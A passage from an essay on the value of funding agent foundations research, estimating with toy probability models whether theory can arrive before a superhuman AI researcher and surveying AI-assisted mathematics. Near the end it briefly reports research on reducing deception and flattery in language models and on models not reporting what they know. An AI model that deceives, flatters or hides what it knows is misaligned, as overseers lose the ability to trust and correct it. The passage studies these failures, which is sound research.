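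Faster AI progress also brings the deadline closer. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in a year and the theory has to be ready by then, the chance of success is 3% at the historical speed and 6% with the 1.7-fold speed-up. If research became ten times faster today, the chance would still be only 28%. A speed-up that large would probably come from the same system that sets the deadline, so it would help most if developers built that system and then waited. Each year of waiting would be worth ten years of ordinary research. A funder who expects governments or companies to agree to this delay should value theory much more highly.

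Forecasters disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that would fail if it came that early and against plans that would fail if it came later. A funder can average over deadlines as well as classes. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the theory has one year to arrive and a 55% chance that it has five. At historical speed, the overall chance of arriving in time is again about 10%, and 85% of that comes from the five-year case. A theory grant therefore succeeds mainly if AI develops more slowly than the most aggressive forecasts predict, just as it succeeds mainly if agent foundations turns out to be like cryptography.

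In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks such forecasts overstate what AI can do in practice. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an earlier forecast by the same group implied. Benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can grade, and real work is messier. If Naam is right, theorists have more time but will get less help from AI, since few tasks are harder to grade than finding a good definition of an agent.

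### Proofs are getting faster, but definitions may not be

The best evidence for a large speed-up is in pure mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

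OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model tried, so we can calculate its success rate, which we can't do for most of the stories about useful mathematics. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. At the historical rate of 1% a year, mathematicians would take almost ten years to settle the same share of a list of famous conjectures. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counted partial progress and many of its problems were probably less famous. Still, it suggests that AI can already find some proofs far more than ten times faster than people do.

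However, those 4,000 problems had already been stated, while agent foundations researchers are mostly still trying to state theirs. If existing knowledge contains the answers, as Altair believes, an AI model might find them by reasoning alone. But nobody knows how to check a definition of an agent the way one can check whether a proof settles a conjecture.

In *The Infinity Project*, Shafto sees a similar gap in AI mathematics generally. He proposes spending $112.5 million over five years to translate all of mathematics into a form that computers can check, and he wants to train AI models on the result. He expects the main difficulty to be getting the models to introduce concepts that help with other problems, not just prove true statements.

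Suppose the 30-year lag consists of ten years to find the definitions, ten to prove the theorems and ten for engineers to adopt the theory. These lengths are also invented. The table gives the chance of finishing within three years. One column treats the lag as a single wait, as before, and the other assumes each stage starts only after the previous one ends.

| What AI makes ten times faster | Single wait | Three stages in order |
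|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.4% |
| Proofs only | 13% | 2% |
| Everything | 63% | 58% |

Speeding up the proofs alone doesn't help much, because the other two stages still take an average of 20 years. The difference in the top row is just as important. With a single wait, some theories reach use almost immediately, but a theory that must pass through three slow stages hardly ever finishes in three years. A funder who uses the 10% figure could overestimate the value of a new theory by a factor of 25, which is more than the difference between the best and worst reference classes in the worked example.

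Work that has already passed the early stages has better odds. Logical induction, for example, already has a definition and theorems, so it would need only the adoption stage. If that stage takes ten years on average, logical induction would have a 26% chance of reaching use within three years, provided it is useful to engineers at all. This favors grants to test and adapt existing theorems over grants to start new theories.

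### Attempts to use AI on agent foundations

Researchers have begun to test how much AI helps with problems in agent foundations. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a researcher's two months of work with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors, which are reasoners that meet the logical induction criterion. They modeled human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI improving over time as another, then asked when the first would be justified in trusting the second. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the mathematics and also wrote proofs for the Lean proof checker.

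The project started with existing definitions. The criterion dates from 2016, and the standard of trust came from earlier work on when one person should defer to another's judgment. The researcher extended that standard to logical inductors. This is easier than inventing a theory of agents from scratch, but it is real agent foundations research. The researcher felt that Claude had passed a tipping point after which it was possible to keep making progress.

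Even so, the researcher was not confident that the work went faster than it would have without AI. Several times, a claim in English differed greatly from the statement Lean had checked. The researcher then spent weeks trying to understand the results, and expected to need at least two more for a rough draft. The model also leaves out some of the hardest problems. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it doesn't account for self-fulfilling predictions. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions describe real people and real AI systems. The researcher concludes that "human discernment is still a bottleneck".

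AI also makes grants harder to evaluate. A paper full of difficult mathematics used to show that somebody had thought hard about the subject, but AI can now produce one for someone who hasn't. In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI largely because an expert admired one result. A funder today should give less weight to technical difficulty and more to whether the researchers can explain why their definitions are the right ones.

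Others have had less success. In a 2026 discussion, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one theorist reports that a colleague, David, tries to give language models work about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts, could sometimes combine a few into a proof, and greatly sped up programming. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because their sentences sounded relevant but made no sense. The pair were still testing newer models, so this assessment may be out of date.

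AI has helped more with theory that already has exact definitions. Resolution, an AI safety startup, used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a major theorem in geometry. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how a researcher and the agents first prepared a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. The agents then took about a week and used an estimated $135,000 of AI processing. Resolution says the proof has already helped it extend a theory of how neural networks learn, and it hopes to use that theory to shape what they learn.

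This lowers C in the formula as well as raising T, since the same job would have taken human experts much longer. But Resolution began with a theorem that mathematicians had proved decades earlier and a theory about networks that people already train. A funder should expect similar savings for the parts of agent foundations that researchers can state exactly, and much smaller ones for the rest.

### AI speeds up the alternatives too

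The chance that nothing else makes the theory redundant will also change as AI improves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the model's scores to improve the method. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop their own methods and did worse.

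Suppose that AI raises the chance of a theory arriving in time from 10% to 63%, but that faster progress elsewhere lowers its chance of avoiding redundancy from 50% to 20%. The chance of both rises from 5% to about 13%, so the grant becomes about two and a half times as valuable, compared with about six times if the chance of avoiding redundancy had stayed at 50%. If that chance fell below about 8%, the speed-up would make the grant less valuable.

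Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so the agents could check their own progress. They contrast these with problems that people can't easily supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. Agent foundations researchers mostly care about the second kind, where an AI doing the research could make mistakes that go unnoticed. Rival methods should therefore improve more slowly on these problems, but so should AI-written theory, because people can't easily check that either.
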